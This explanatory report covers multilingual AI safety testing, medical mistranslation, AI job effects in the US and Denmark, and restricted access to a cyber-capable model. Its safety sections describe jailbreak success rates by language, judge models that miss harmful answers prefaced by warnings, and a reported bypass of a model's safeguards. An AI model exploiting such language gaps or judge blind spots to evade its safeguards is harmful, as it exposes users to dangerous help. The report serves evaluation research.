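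Across Amharic and Tigrinya, 46.6% of the discharge sentences and 38.5% of the public health sentences lost their meaning in translation. In each language, more than 17% of the mistranslated discharge sentences carried a high clinical risk. Google Translate consistently made the insecticide error in Tigrinya, so a patient would have read that the hospital had given them insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to take by mouth. Other Tigrinya translations changed "smallpox" to "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" to "diabetes". Amharic translations omitted the word "amoxicillin" from a dosage instruction and changed a weight warning from 5 pounds to 5 kilograms.

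These percentages do not show how often Google Translate fails in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers chose sentences to bring out many kinds of error. They translated candidate sentences into the target language and back, measured how much each had changed, and picked some from every level of change. They also selected for medical terms. A random sample would probably contain fewer failures. The study involved no patients, so it identifies a hazard but does not measure how often patients are exposed to it or injured by it.

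Nigatu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the errors without changing Google Translate. When a language model reworded the English before translation, the share of Amharic discharge sentences with high clinical risk fell by 3.6 percentage points. Translating through Arabic, a related language with far more text, cut the Tigrinya share by 6.8 points. Neither method fixed the insecticide error, because rewording cannot supply a medical term that the system lacks. The researchers suggest collecting translations of medical terms and adding them to the training data, which would be fairly cheap once the wrong terms were known.

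### Where language enters a safety test

Nigatu and colleagues tested whether a tool did its job. Most safety tests of chatbots measure how often a model responds harmfully, and they follow roughly the same steps:

1. Testers collect prompts. Some request something harmful, and others are innocent questions that look similar.
2. They run each prompt through the model and save the response.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a second language model, compares each response with written criteria and marks it acceptable or unacceptable.
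4. The testers divide the number of unacceptable responses by the total to get an unsafe rate.

Testers often start from English prompts and translate them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems government testers had when they did this for nine languages. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin wording. Some prompts mixed languages because they contained foreign names. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some prompts no longer tested malicious use.

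Responses that make no sense are hard to score. When one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, it gave a muddled life story of a film star, then switched to English and gave facts about the actress Reese Witherspoon. Such an answer helps nobody do harm, but testers have to decide whether to count it as safe. Their choice can determine whether a model that barely knows a language looks safe or dangerous in it. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses are harmful, 40 are good and 40 make no sense (invented figures). The unsafe rate is 20% if testers count nonsense as harmless, 33% if they leave it out, and 60% if they count it as unsafe.

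Then there is the judge. Developers and testers like model judges because they are fast and cheap, but a judge can also be worse in some languages than in others. If *u* is the true unsafe rate, *m* the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, then:

measured unsafe rate = u × (1 − m) + (1 − u) × f

A hypothetical model gives unsafe responses 10% of the time in English and 20% of the time in Telugu. The judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in both languages, but it misses 10% of unsafe responses in English and 50% in Telugu. The measured unsafe rates are then 10.8% in English and 11.6% in Telugu, although the true rate is twice as high in Telugu.

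### Why English safety training carries over only partly

A chatbot learns languages and safe behaviour at different stages. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which gives it some ability in every language in that text. They then fine-tune it to refuse dangerous requests, using example answers and people's ratings. This second stage relies mainly on English data, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). A model can therefore be capable of answering a harmful question in Swahili but have had little training in refusing one in that language.

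Some safety training in English carries over to other languages, probably because models handle meaning in a partly shared way across languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found evidence that models make decisions about meaning in English even when working in another language. If they did so completely, a refusal learned in English would work in every language. But the paper warns that knowledge may not be universal across languages, in which case models may need safety tuning in each one.

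In an early experiment, *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues (2024) measured harmful responses from Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. They tested five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa and Urdu).

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful responses in English | Average, five high-resource languages | Average, five low-resource languages |
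|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 86% | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Meta's safety-trained chat version | 30% | 35.6% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned by the researchers on English examples only | 43% | 65.6% | About 80% |

Meta's training removed more than half of the harmful responses in the first group of languages and less than a third in the second. The researchers' own English-only training halved the rate of harmful responses in English but had no measurable effect in the low-resource languages. In French, the rate rose from 70% to 76%. Llama 2 is long out of date, so these rates do not apply to current models, but developers still train in the same two stages.

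How much English safety training carries over to another language seems to depend on the model's prior ability in that language. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) summarises work by Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that English training against bias and toxic language transferred partly, and that the extent varied widely with the amount of text in the target language. The training also often made the model's writing in that language worse. A developer who relies on transfer may therefore get a modest gain in safety but a less useful product, and the gain would be smallest in the languages with the least text.

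### How much of the research covers other languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications. Among those from 2024, 118 (77%) dealt only with English and 35 covered other languages. The English-only share is similar for test data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English.

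Most of the remaining fifth or so don't focus on low-resource languages such as Tigrinya. Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from 2019 to 2026. Only 7 of the 27 that tested safety focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that tested general ability. The two researchers had looked for multilingual and non-English work and included only two English-only benchmarks, so the share among all safety benchmarks must be lower. The ability benchmarks show that people can write good tests in these languages. One was built with linguists working across 22 Indian languages, a scale that no one has attempted in a safety benchmark for India.

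Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the 37 benchmarks. Most of the others mixed native, translated and machine-generated material. Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 18 on criteria such as dialect, local kinds of harm, and separate results for each language. The totals ranged from 3 to 14. These scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, 51% of the individual marks matched exactly and 92% were within one point.

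Mustafa and Wu distinguish between languages that lack digital text and languages that lack safety tests. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers and relatively little digital text, but researchers have built safety benchmarks for it, as they have for Arabic and Indonesian. Almost no benchmarks exist for the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, or for the Indigenous languages of the Americas. Benchmarks tend to exist where institutions have money. Singapore, for example, has its own test set for Singlish, Malay and Tamil. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes its tasks, which range from replying to abusive remarks to writing content that people could spread online.

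The label "low-resource" can also hide the gap. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the first systematic review devoted to African and other low-resource languages, earlier surveys had included African languages in the general low-resource category. A claim that a model does reasonably well "in low-resource languages" may be based on results for Bengali and Urdu.

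Nobody expects a safety test in every language, since an unsafe chatbot can hardly harm people in a language it doesn't speak. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimate that more than 90% of living languages have little or no access to AI tools. They also built an index of how ready each language and its speakers are for AI development. The Panel draws on their work for its estimate that over 1,000 of the world's 7,000 or so languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. Translating 700 prompts into 1,000 languages would take 700,000 translations, or $3.5 million at an invented price of $5 each. If people then spent two minutes judging each response (also an invented figure), testing one model would take about 23,000 hours, or 13 years of one person's work. The translations are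 a modest, one-time expense, but the judging has to be repeated for every new model.

### The joint tests led by Singapore

Vij and colleagues describe the largest attempt by governments to share the work of testing AI safety in multiple languages. AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union took part, led by Singapore. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts. A third model judged the responses, and people then checked them in each language.

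Human evaluators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly better in English, with every other language within about 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Weak safeguards in any language matter beyond its speakers because they can help people anywhere misuse a model.

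Some results went against the usual pattern. English did worse than other languages on privacy, trailing the best language by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The Canadian team found that a response was as likely to be acceptable in Cantonese but not English as the other way round, though it tested a smaller set of prompts that left out jailbreaking. In Swahili, the choice of model mattered more than the language, with the two models differing by up to 31 percentage points.

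The human and automated judges disagreed most in a language with plenty of text:

| Language | Responses on which human and model judges disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The model judge and the human annotator disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted this response because of the warning, and the annotator did not. Mistakes of this kind all lower the measured unsafe rate, so they don't cancel out over a large sample. Politeness may add to the difficulty, because the models tended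 to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and a judge looking for "I cannot" could overlook a politer refusal.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, and that caution is justified. A category with 100 prompts and an 80% score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, as large as many of the differences between languages. Most languages had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run. The partners also kept the two models anonymous. One model officially supports several of the languages and the other lists only English, which may or may not explain the wide difference between them in Swahili. A Kenyan ministry choosing between the two could not tell from the results which one is much safer in Swahili.

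A later round tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in English and eight other languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Drawing on lessons from the earlier round, the partners used two model judges instead of one, translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task to see what changed, and had people record more about the quality of each output. Translating the instructions is useful because a judge given criteria in English and a response in Telugu could misinterpret either one.

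### How a model can pass on average and fail in one language

Mustafa and Wu found that benchmarks often combine languages into one score. This can conceal a high rate of unsafe responses in one language. In a hypothetical example, a regulator approves any model that gives unsafe responses to no more than 5% of test prompts worldwide, and testers run equal numbers of prompts in ten languages. A model that gave unsafe responses to half the prompts in one language and none in the other nine would be approved.

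| | Share of users | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nine well-covered languages | 98% | 3% in each |
| Tenth language | 2% | 20% |
| Average with equal weight for each language | | 4.7% |
| Average weighted by users | | 3.3% |

The model passes either way, although one in five responses in the tenth language is unsafe. Weighting by users better reflects the typical user's experience but makes the failure harder to see. If every response in the tenth language were unsafe, the weighted average would be 4.94% and the model would still pass.

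The regulator could require a pass in each language separately, but this works only with enough prompts. Suppose a different model has a true unsafe rate of 3% in all ten languages, so it should pass. With 100 prompts per language, it would score above 5% by chance about 8% of the time in any one language, and about 57% of the time in at least one of the ten. With 1,000 prompts per language, such false alarms almost disappear. A rule that protects speakers of small languages therefore requires about as many prompts in their languages as in English, but prompts and qualified judges are hardest to find in those languages. Until enough are available, testers can at least publish the result for each language with its margin of error.

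### Whether newer models are closing the gap

One counterargument is that the problem will solve itself as models improve. Two tests give this some support. In the joint exercise, safety results in Swahili and Telugu were not catastrophically worse than in English, even for models from 2024. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (June 2026), a larger test, measured in 38 languages how readily six models told users what they wanted to hear. Google's Gemma 3 and the Indian model Sarvam-M limited this behavior in the low-resource languages they were trained on.

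Outside those languages, sycophancy rose steeply in all six models on the same test. It rose about as much on safety-critical topics as on harmless ones. Better training evidently helps in the languages that developers include, but little of the benefit seems to reach other languages.

Medical translation shows a similar pattern. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested newer systems, including Google's Gemini. Gemini translated a phrase about a patient's history of diabetes from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, as a question about a name "given in the sugar". It translated a sentence from Kanuri, which is spoken around Lake Chad, into one with the opposite meaning. The errors in better-supported languages were of the same types but fewer and milder, and a reader could sometimes guess the meaning, as when "shortness of breath" came out as "breath runs out".

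The Panel takes the pessimistic side, writing in July 2026 that gaps in general performance between dominant and under-represented languages "persist and are not narrowing". It separately states that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, but cites only two studies for this. One is Nigatu and colleagues' test of Google Translate, which did not examine a chatbot's safeguards. The other, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), tested four language models of that time and found ChatGPT markedly less safe outside English. The statement is probably right, given the newer results on sycophancy, but the two studies are weak support for a claim about the models of 2026.

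Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap between languages. Suppose the unsafe rate falls from 10% to 2% in English and from 30% to 10% in Tigrinya (invented figures). The gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 8 when measured as a difference, but widens from three times the English rate to five times when measured as a ratio. Published results use both measures. Mustafa and Wu cite one benchmark on which safety scores were about 56% in Chinese and 46% in Swahili, and another on which low-resource languages drew harmful responses at three times the rate of high-resource ones. For a clinic in Tigray, the 10% matters most, because the number of patients harmed depends on it.

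The gap is probably closing for languages that developers train on deliberately and persisting for most others. Giving successive models the same prompts in the same languages would test this directly. Singapore has put the joint exercise's prompts online, so anyone could run them on a current model, but a better score would be hard to interpret because the prompts may be in the new model's training data. A fair comparison would need new prompts of equal difficulty, preferably written by native speakers, that the testers kept private until they had finished.

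## Job effects measured in the United States and Denmark

Repeating a study of jobs in another country requires years of records on who worked, where, and for how much pay, so it is much harder than translating a set of test prompts and running it again. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compares findings from two rich countries on how AI has affected employment so far. In the United States, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In Denmark, the effects on employment, hours and wages have been near zero. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Both research teams have since updated their papers, and the details make that interpretation doubtful.

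### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by *job exposure*, the extent to which a language model could take over or speed up the tasks in a job. Job exposure is narrower than exposure in the risk formula because it does not measure whether anyone at the workplace uses AI.

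Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would stand at 110% of its old level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The same measure gave 15% on data to July 2025, in line with the Panel's figure, so the gap has grown since.

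Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people than before but did not dismiss more. Base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude mainly to hand over tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it mainly to support their own work.

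### Other explanations for the American decline

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from the rest in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, and it still holds when they exclude computer occupations. But controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Which estimate is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of the real effect. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the lower estimate is closer to the truth.

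The pandemic also distorts the trend. By mid-2020 the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain and had returned the exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. A return to normal should not account for the further loss of about 17 points.

National data raise more doubt about the size of the effect. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the smaller figure includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's 2024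 change to the survey's population weights, since unweighted counts give a gap of 4.7 points. ADP's clients are also larger than average, so young people they didn't hire may have found work at smaller firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. A decline in hiring therefore looks real, at least in office work, but its size and cause are still uncertain.

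### Chatbot users and their colleagues in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could observe who uses AI, which the ADP records do not show. With Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

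Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = change among adopters − change among comparable non-adopters

Workers who used chatbots and whose employers encouraged it earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, but this gap existed before ChatGPT was released. After the release, earnings and hours changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

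The work did change. Chatbot users were more likely to move to a new occupation, and some took on new tasks such as checking AI-written text. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring their students' use of it.

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Payrolls of ADP's clients | Surveys linked to official records |
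| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Comparison | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation |
| Main result | 19% shortfall in employment at ages 22–25 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

### The same decline in both countries

Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces did so, and the estimates allow for an extra decline of at most a third of a point at each. Adoption could therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall.

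The two countries may differ less than the Panel suggests, because the difference in methods alone could produce the contrast. In a hypothetical country, managers hear that AI will soon do junior office work, and they all cut junior hiring by 10%, whether or not their own firm uses a chatbot. Hiring in less exposed occupations stays the same. Comparing occupations, as the American researchers did, would show a 10% decline. Comparing firms within an occupation, as the Danish researchers did, would show no difference, because firms that use chatbots and firms that don't made the same cut.

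Economists call the part that cancels out the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think it is small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark remained stable at 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But everyone in the sample had a job in one of those occupations, so the survey excluded graduates whom nobody had hired. The researchers mention anticipatory hiring freezes and changes in the wider economy as possible causes of the decline.

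The different end dates do not fully explain the contrast, since the gap in the ADP data was already large in 2024. Labour-market institutions are also a weak explanation, because hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States. The best test would be to repeat the Danish comparison on American payrolls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot do this because ADP anonymises its clients, which prevents anyone from matching them to data on which firms use AI.

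### Estimates of job exposure in poorer countries

Both studies cover employees whose wages are officially recorded. A street trader in Nairobi or a typist in Lagos who works for cash would appear in neither kind of record. In a country where most work is informal, meaning unregistered and outside labour law, the American and Danish results directly concern only a minority of workers. Researchers have filled much of this gap with estimates of how exposed jobs are to AI.

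The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found lower job exposure to AI in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones, the Panel reports. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) points the same way. The Nepali outlet Himal Press (2026), in *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones*, gives its main figures:

| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
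|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

A smaller percentage of jobs is at risk in developing countries, but these countries have 80% of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. If the percentages above apply to that split, the jobs at risk in developing countries make up 3.6% of all jobs worldwide (0.80 × 4.5%), and those in high-income countries make up 2.8% (0.20 × 14.2%). More than half of the jobs at risk would then be in the countries with the least evidence about them.

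Poorer countries could also get the losses before the gains. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, covers 135 countries. According to a summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, people whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so they can come under pressure quickly, while many of those whom AI could help lack a reliable connection. Earlier ILO and World Bank work found that the exposed workers in Latin America were mainly urban, educated and formally employed.

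Data on actual use fit this pattern. Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate in the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* that the time AI now saves worldwide is worth about $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. They find that AI use in developing economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals, and they identify the lack of English as an official language as one barrier to wider use.

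None of these figures measures jobs lost or gained. Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean* reports that generative AI could reshape nearly one in four jobs in Southeast Asia, including the Philippines, but "reshape" could mean anything from losing a job to writing emails faster. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of American occupations grew by about 4%, so employment can grow even where exposure is high. The Panel cites more direct evidence from Kenya, where studies found better outcomes when health workers had AI support in English, but those studies concern how well people do their work, not how many of them clinics employ.

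A fall in youth employment would be hard to interpret even with good local records. According to the ILO, cited in Tuoi Tre News' *Global youth unemployment rises amid sluggish job creation and looming AI risk* (2026), youth unemployment rose worldwide in 2025 as growth weakened and firms created few jobs. A ministry that saw fewer young clerks at work would have to separate the effect of AI from that of an ordinary slump, which researchers are still trying to do in the United States.

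### When a finding carries over

In the simplest case, firms in the United States and the Philippines both hire fewer junior staff when a chatbot costs less than a junior salary. A Manila bank that pays its clerks a small fraction of an American junior salary has less reason to cut hiring. But American companies that use a Manila call centre can compare its price with that of a chatbot, so the American finding may apply better to the call centre than to the bank. American payroll data would not show job losses at the call centre.

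Even with the same mechanism, the national effect depends on the mix of workers. If the mix differs, an analyst can reweight the results:

national effect = sum over all groups of (share of workers × effect in the group)

Suppose AI cuts employment by 15% among young workers in exposed jobs and has no effect on anyone else (all figures here are invented). If those workers make up 6% of the workforce in one country and 1% in another, total employment falls by 0.9% in the first and 0.15% in the second.

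Reweighting works only if each group responds in the same way in both places. This assumption is doubtful even within the United States. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West but only about 7% in the South. It also fell most in the states that use Claude most, so an analyst might get better results by adjusting for AI use as well as age and occupation. Reweighting also requires data on every group, so it cannot estimate the effect on subsistence farmers from a sample that contains none.

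### A national range from partial evidence

Suppose an assessor wants to know how AI has changed the earnings of the average worker in a country where the groups covered by foreign studies make up only 15% of workers. All the figures in this example are invented. After reweighting, the assessor believes that AI has changed earnings in the measured groups by between −6% and −2%. For the other 85%, the assessor can say only that the change lies somewhere between −10% and +10%. The limits for the whole country are then:

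lowest = 0.15 × (−6%) + 0.85 × (−10%) = −9.4%

highest = 0.15 × (−2%) + 0.85 × 10% = +8.2%

The assessor cannot tell whether AI has made workers poorer or richer. Reporting only −4%, the middle of the foreign estimate, would hide nearly all of the uncertainty.

The unmeasured 85% of the workforce consists of farm workers (45%), informal traders and service workers in towns (30%), and employees of small formal firms (10%). The table shows how much the range would shrink if a new study narrowed the estimated effect for one of these groups to between −2% and +2%, or if a perfect study showed the effect in the measured groups to be exactly −4%.

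| New evidence | National range | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9.4% to +8.2% | 17.6 |
| Perfect study of the groups already measured | −9.1% to +7.9% | 17.0 |
| Study of small formal firms | −8.6% to +7.4% | 16.0 |
| Study of informal town workers | −7.0% to +5.8% | 12.8 |
| Study of farm workers | −5.8% to +4.6% | 10.4 |
| Studies of all three unmeasured groups | −2.6% to +1.4% | 4.0 |

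Another excellent study of the kind done in Denmark would narrow the range by 0.6 points. A rougher study of farm workers would narrow it by 7.2 points, twelve times as much. A study narrows the range by the group's share of workers multiplied by the reduction in uncertainty about that group.

A simple survey of AI use might narrow the national range slightly more than the study of farm earnings. If it showed that AI affected only one farm worker in ten, and the change for each of them was still between −10% and +10%, the average for all farm workers would lie between −1% and +1%, and the national range would shrink to 9.5 points. However, the survey would have to count farmers whom AI affects indirectly, for instance because a buyer uses it to set prices.

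The case against using foreign results is weaker if exposure really is concentrated among formal, educated workers, as in Latin America. Most of the unmeasured 85% may then have experienced very little change, and the formal sector's result would account for most of the national effect. But people who fail to get office jobs still have to earn a living, and in a country without unemployment benefits many would turn to informal trade. This could lower earnings for traders who have never used AI, and formal employment records would not show that loss.

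### What statistical offices would need

The Panel says AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and AI developers give them more access to data. It wants measurement that protects privacy and keeps costs down, so that countries can track jobs, wages, productivity, trade and the distribution of gains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the ideal data for studying American jobs as frequent records on every worker, including age and occupation. Denmark's records come close, and its statistical office can add information on AI use by sending surveys to every resident's digital mailbox and matching the answers to official records. Few poorer countries could copy this soon. Where most work is informal, even perfect tax records would leave out most workers, so much of the data would have to come from household surveys.

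Developers' data could help, but a chatbot company that can see what a user asks for usually doesn't know the user's employer or wage. A statistical office may know both but not whether the person uses AI. Joining the two datasets requires some way to identify the person, which privacy protection removes. Firms also have commercial reasons to limit access. ADP, for instance, may review research based on its records to prevent the disclosure of confidential information.

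Aggregated data avoid some of these problems but tend to lose small groups. Anthropic's index of how people use Claude, one of the sources for the American study, leaves out tasks with too few conversations. Such a rule removes more information about countries with few users. Suppose a developer samples a million conversations, of which 2,000 come from Kenya, and sorts them into 600 occupations (invented figures). Each occupation would average about three Kenyan conversations, so a rule that hid any count below 15 would remove most occupations from the Kenyan data. Pooling several months of data would help but would delay the results. The industry would still lack a common standard, and the data would still miss downloaded models.

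Statistical offices could meanwhile add a few questions to their existing labour surveys about whether people use AI at work, for which tasks, and whether their employers or customers use it. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be especially valuable, because researchers could then compare changes over time, as they did in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard could show that the 9% pay gap predated ChatGPT only because they had records from before its release. An office that starts now is too late to collect such a baseline for call-centre staff and programmers, but a survey in the next year or two could still provide one for farmers and market traders whom AI has barely reached.

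## Dangerous capabilities and incidents known first to a few companies and governments

A statistical office can start a labour survey without a foreign company's permission, but it needs that permission to examine an AI model kept on the company's own servers, as does a central bank or a safety institute. Outsiders learn of dangers in the newest frontier models when the developer tells them or when something goes wrong in public. In 2026, they learned in these ways of a capability that the American developer Anthropic had found in its own model, and of a break-in by an OpenAI agent that OpenAI took weeks to notice.

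### Who got access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive use.

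Anthropic's eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, all have their headquarters in the United States, and the only bank among them was JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Many partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement, and Anthropic was already discussing it with US officials. The announcement mentions no talks with any other government.

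Organisations in other countries got access in stages. On 16 April an Anthropic executive said British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries, but the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. None of these seven is in Africa or Latin America, though some of the others may be.

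Anthropic estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by reach makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, and many of the partners maintain software that governments around the world use. But this puts small countries at a disadvantage. Even a power company that served all of Rwanda's roughly 14 million people would fall far short of 100 million.

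Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more strongly safeguarded Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials gave no written details of their concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

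Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test those safeguards before the launch. It is the only non-American government body that Anthropic mentions in this role, and the order against all foreign nationals, as worded, would have covered the institute's staff too. The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners could presumably still use Mythos Preview.

Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. The government had not publicly explained how it chose them, according to *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026).

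In October Anthropic moved to three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is open to approved security and life-science organisations, according to TrustList's product directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic also offered it to verified security teams in the US public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). In eight months, access had widened from about 50 invited organisations to any that pass Anthropic's checks. But a foreign bank or ministry still depends on the company's approval, and June's order showed that the US government can overrule the company.

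Some governments outside this circle want more than access to a particular model. Orembo reports that at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, a Pakistani delegate observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries.

### The security case for restricting access

A model that helps defenders find software flaws can help attackers find the same ones, so restricting access gives defenders a head start. Finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing them. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to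 everyone.

The value of the head start depends on its length. In a hypothetical example, partners who know of 5,000 flaws and repair 200 a week need 25 weeks to repair them all. If attackers get a comparable model after 13 weeks, 2,400 of those flaws are still open, but if they get it after 26 weeks, none are. The advantage was bound to be short, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June.

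People without access also benefit, because much of the software is shared. When a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, any server in Lagos that installs the update becomes safer. A hospital that updates its machines late benefits less, because attackers can study the update to find the flaw it repairs. Glasswing partners are also unlikely to look at code written for a single hospital, such as a patient database built by a local contractor.

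Anthropic also gave outsiders some evidence without helping attackers. For many unrepaired flaws, it published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. Outsiders can't work out the description from the hash, but once the owner has repaired the flaw and Anthropic has released the description, they can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had found the flaw by April.

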